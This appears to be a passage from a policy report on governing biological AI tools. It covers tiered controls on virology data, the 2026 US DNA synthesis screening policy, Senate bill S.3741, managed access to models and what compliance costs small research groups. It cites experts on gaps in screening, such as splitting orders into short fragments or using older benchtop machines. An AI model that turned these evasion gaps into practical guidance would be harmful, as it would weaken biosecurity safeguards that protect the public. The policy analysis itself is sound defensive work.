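A biological model can only learn what its training data contain, so another approach is to control the most dangerous data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4 and modelled on laboratory safety levels. Each level adds controls to those below it. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, the controls would concentrate on new virology data, especially data from experiments that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how well it evades immunity. Nearly all other biological data would stay open.

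There is reasonable evidence that withholding data weakens a model on related tasks. ESM3's developers removed viral proteins from the training data for the open version of their protein model. That version was much worse at predicting which viral mutations would succeed than a small version trained on unfiltered data, though its general performance barely suffered.

Scientists already accept similar controls on medical records. Rivera describes All of Us, a federal programme that holds Americans' genetic and health data. To see the detailed records, researchers must take training, pass an exam and agree to a code of conduct, and their institution must sign a contract taking responsibility for them. They do this once, and after that they only have to describe each new project. A similar system for virus data would take a university team perhaps a few days. It would shut out an independent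 researcher, who has no institution to sign the contract, unless the archive offered another route.

The show notes to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with two of the proposal's authors, mention conditions on NIH grants and a mandatory federal regime as means of enforcement. They add that the United States generates most of the data that would fall in the high tiers, so a US rule alone would have a wide effect.

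The controls would do little about data that are already public, such as the virus sequences that outsiders used to fine-tune the Evo models. Data levels would therefore mainly slow future models that need better data than anyone has today. Vaccine designers also need those data, and Rivera warns that rich laboratories could get around the restrictions by producing their own. In an outbreak, scientists want to share results within days. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposed levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. An emergency exception seems necessary, but someone would have to be ready to grant it quickly.

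### DNA synthesis companies

Most laboratories buy their synthetic DNA from specialist companies, and on 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy for those purchases. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the policy replaces a system in which suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now verify the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to use only those suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA or benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory).

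An approved supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), check who the customer is, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, a benchtop machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

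The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, including many of the small groups that laboratory rules already fail to cover. They can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. NTI expects that suppliers serving both private customers and those the policy covers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

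The rules have gaps even for federal grantees. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes several American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 letters from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

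U.S. Senate bill S.3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would cover everyone else by applying to any company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever pays for the research. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules on screening orders and checking customers. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, for example by placing suspicious orders. Suppliers would send information about worrying orders to a shared system, which could detect when somebody splits a dangerous sequence among several companies. A court could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual who broke the rules and $750,000 against a company.

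The duties in S.3741 fall on suppliers, so a small research group would mainly face questions, delays and perhaps slightly higher prices. Clearly harmless sequences would be exempt from customer checks, which should spare most hobbyists. Suppliers could also offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, but a new start-up or community laboratory would have no record and might wait longer.

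According to Senator Cotton's office, supporters of the bill include EBRC and the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Companies that already screen have a commercial interest in making their competitors pay for screening too, but that doesn't make them wrong. Sponsors introduced S.3741 in January 2026 and a House bill, H.R. 10197, in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both went to committee and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants one combined bill early in the next Congress.

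A law on sales to Americans would also affect foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that such market-access rules might spread screening abroad without a treaty, because companies would adopt it to keep their American customers. S.3741 would not cover an American company's sales to customers overseas, but NTI would like it to.

The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* goes further, calling for federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, with approval before each purchase and a record of every transfer. That could make it harder for community laboratories to get the used machines they rely on, depending on which equipment counted as sensitive.

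DNA screening is one of the last chances to stop an attack, and Rivera advises against relying on it alone. Before their developers updated them, several popular screening programs missed more than 10% of dangerous sequences redesigned by AI. Screening also does nothing about small groups whose AI systems break into computers or manipulate people, because those groups never order DNA.

### Shared testing and managed access

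A five-person team cannot employ a toxicologist, a virologist and a security engineer to examine one model, but many teams could share these experts. CAISI or a government-funded laboratory could test small groups' models for free. A team might then volunteer a model that it would never have paid to test. RAND plans a self-assessment calculator as part of a wider observatory, which would track new biological tools automatically, publish summaries and reserve detailed assessments for governments. Only teams that want an assessment would use the calculator, and its estimate would depend on what they enter.

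A team that finds its model is dangerous needs an option besides publishing or deleting it. One is managed access, in which users apply to use the model and run it on the developer's computers, without receiving the weights. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI by Carter and Butchello (2026), divides biological tools into four levels of risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes access at the two extremes. Anyone could use a very low-risk tool, such as one that predicts how proteins interact, without any checks. For a high-risk tool, such as a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and on experimental data about them, users would have to document their project and work under an institution's supervision.

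In a white paper for EBRC, Rivera objects that most academic groups could not afford managed access. They would have to pay for servers, build the software that connects users to the model, and maintain both, usually without extra money or staff. They would also have to decide which applicants to trust, and biologists are not trained to do that. Rivera concludes that managed access is not appropriate for today's biological tools, partly because nobody has defined the threats clearly enough to say which tools need it.

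A rough calculation supports the point about cost. Suppose a small model runs all year on a chip rented at $2 an hour, and a half-time employee who costs $75,000 a year maintains the service and checks applicants. The chip costs about $17,500 a year, so the total is about $92,500, or 18.5% of a $500,000 project. After five years the service has cost about $462,500, almost as much as the project, and the grant will probably have ended long before then. Most of the money goes to the employee, so cheaper chips would not help much.

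As a partial solution, Rivera suggests that the Department of Energy's national laboratories host high-risk models for groups that can't. If one full-time employee there could manage ten models, the staff cost per model would fall from $75,000 to $15,000 a year, and the group would pay nothing if the government covered it. CEPI's platform could do something similar for the projects it supports. The funder Sentinel Bio is CEPI's partner in that work and also paid for NTI's framework, so CEPI's and NTI's support for managed access is not fully independent.

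Carter and Butchello respond to the worry about fairness by pointing out that a hosted model can reach more people, because users don't need powerful computers of their own. That is true of biologists who only want to run a model, but less so of those who want to modify it. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that checking customers makes more sense than filtering for dangerous requests or outputs, which works poorly in biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do. They base their approach on the rules banks follow against money laundering.

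Promotion and tenure standards are an obstacle that money would not remove. The Virginia academic, who sits on committees that decide on both, writes that it took years to persuade them to reward open code and published weights, and that most would not see a restricted release as much of an achievement. Universities could change these standards at little expense, though the commentary suggests it would take years.

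### What a fixed cost does to a small budget

Many compliance costs barely depend on the size of the project. Somebody has to read the law, write a safety plan and arrange tests whether the model cost a few thousand dollars or a few hundred million. Suppose this costs $200,000, enough for one specialist's salary and some outside testing. That is 40% of a $500,000 budget but 0.02% of a $1 billion one. A team of five might have to let two people go. The cost would be below 2% only for projects with budgets above $10 million.

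The small group pays so much partly because it can't hire a specialist for only a tenth of the year. If a shared service employed specialists at $200,000 a year and each reviewed ten models a year, a review would cost $20,000, or 4% of the project. A ten-hour questionnaire would cost $1,000, or 0.2%. These prices are invented, and a test that needed laboratory work could cost far more, but the differences are so large that the choice of method probably matters more than the exact figures.

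The two-stage system would cost an average of only $11,000 per model, but a flagged team that had to pay for its own $200,000 evaluation would lose 40% of its budget for answering honestly. Publicly funding the second stage would cost $6 million a year on the same assumptions.

### Losses to open science and work out of sight

Restrictions on models also hinder other scientists. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without its code, a group of researchers protested that even the journal's reviewers had not seen the code. Outside users could run only ten jobs a day, and only with certain small molecules. Researchers had already rebuilt the previous version as an open model called OpenFold. Such rebuilding wastes scientists' time, and it means that restricting a model may keep it out of dangerous hands only until somebody copies it.

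Restricting models to hosted services would hinder fine-tuning most. The teams that built on ESM-2 could not have made their models in the same way if they could only have queried it through a hosted service. A host could offer to do the fine-tuning and keep the resulting weights, but it would also have to examine the new training data. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*) that open tools and data from academia concern her more than companies' tools, which are mostly restricted already. She too would limit only the datasets most open to misuse, and she thinks AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

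Burdensome rules could also lead small groups to hide their work. A team might stop describing its training data, publish under a false name or replace a grant with private investment. Little evidence supports this fear or the similar one about biosafety rules, but a small model would be easier to hide than a virus laboratory. The risk is lowest where a group gains something by coming forward, such as free testing or computing time, and highest where an honest test result only costs the group money.

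Which checks work depends largely on who the newcomers are. If they are mostly short of money and experience, as GovAI assumes in its argument about accidents, many will accept help and fill in a short questionnaire. A questionnaire will not stop someone who wants to cause harm, though DNA screening might. For biological models, the best value therefore seems to be a questionnaire from funders and data archives, free testing for the few projects it flags, and DNA screening that covers every customer. No comparable set of checks exists for programmers who modify downloaded language models. They may not need grants, restricted data or DNA.

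The costs in the table use the assumptions above, for a project with a budget of $500,000.

| Option | Small groups it reaches | Cost to a small group | How to enforce it | Who could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | All, in principle | $20,000 to $200,000 for a full evaluation, unless the state pays | Penalties for hiding results | Groups that never test |
| Low compute threshold for biology | Most teams that train biological models | About $1,000 if it triggers only a form | Checks on declared training runs | Very small models; fine-tuning |
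| Official designation | Groups whose models officials notice | Nothing until designation | Orders and fines | Groups that publish weights before officials act |
| Large companies only | None | None | Company accounts | All small groups |
| Funders' conditions | Grant-funded teams | A few hours for harmless work | Loss of funding | Investor-funded and self-funded groups |
| Computing providers | Groups that rent or receive computing time | A few questions | Refusal of service | Owners of their own chips; customers who lie |
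| Hosting sites | Anyone who publishes on a large site | Almost nothing | Rules for a few large sites | Groups that publish elsewhere |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Groups that need new, sensitive virus data | A few days; more without an institution | Grant conditions or a federal law | Users of data that are already public |
| DNA screening, November 2026 policy | Federally funded laboratories | Purchases from approved suppliers only | Loss of funding; fraud law | Private laboratories and individuals |
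| DNA screening, S.3741 | Nearly all American buyers of synthetic DNA | Questions, delays and perhaps higher prices | Audits and damages against suppliers | Owners of older machines; anyone who needs no synthetic DNA |
| Shared testing and RAND's calculator | Volunteers | Staff time | None needed | Anyone who doesn't volunteer |
| Managed access | Teams with high-risk models | About $92,500 a year alone; little with public hosting | Grant conditions or a licence | Teams that publish weights; people who rebuild the model |
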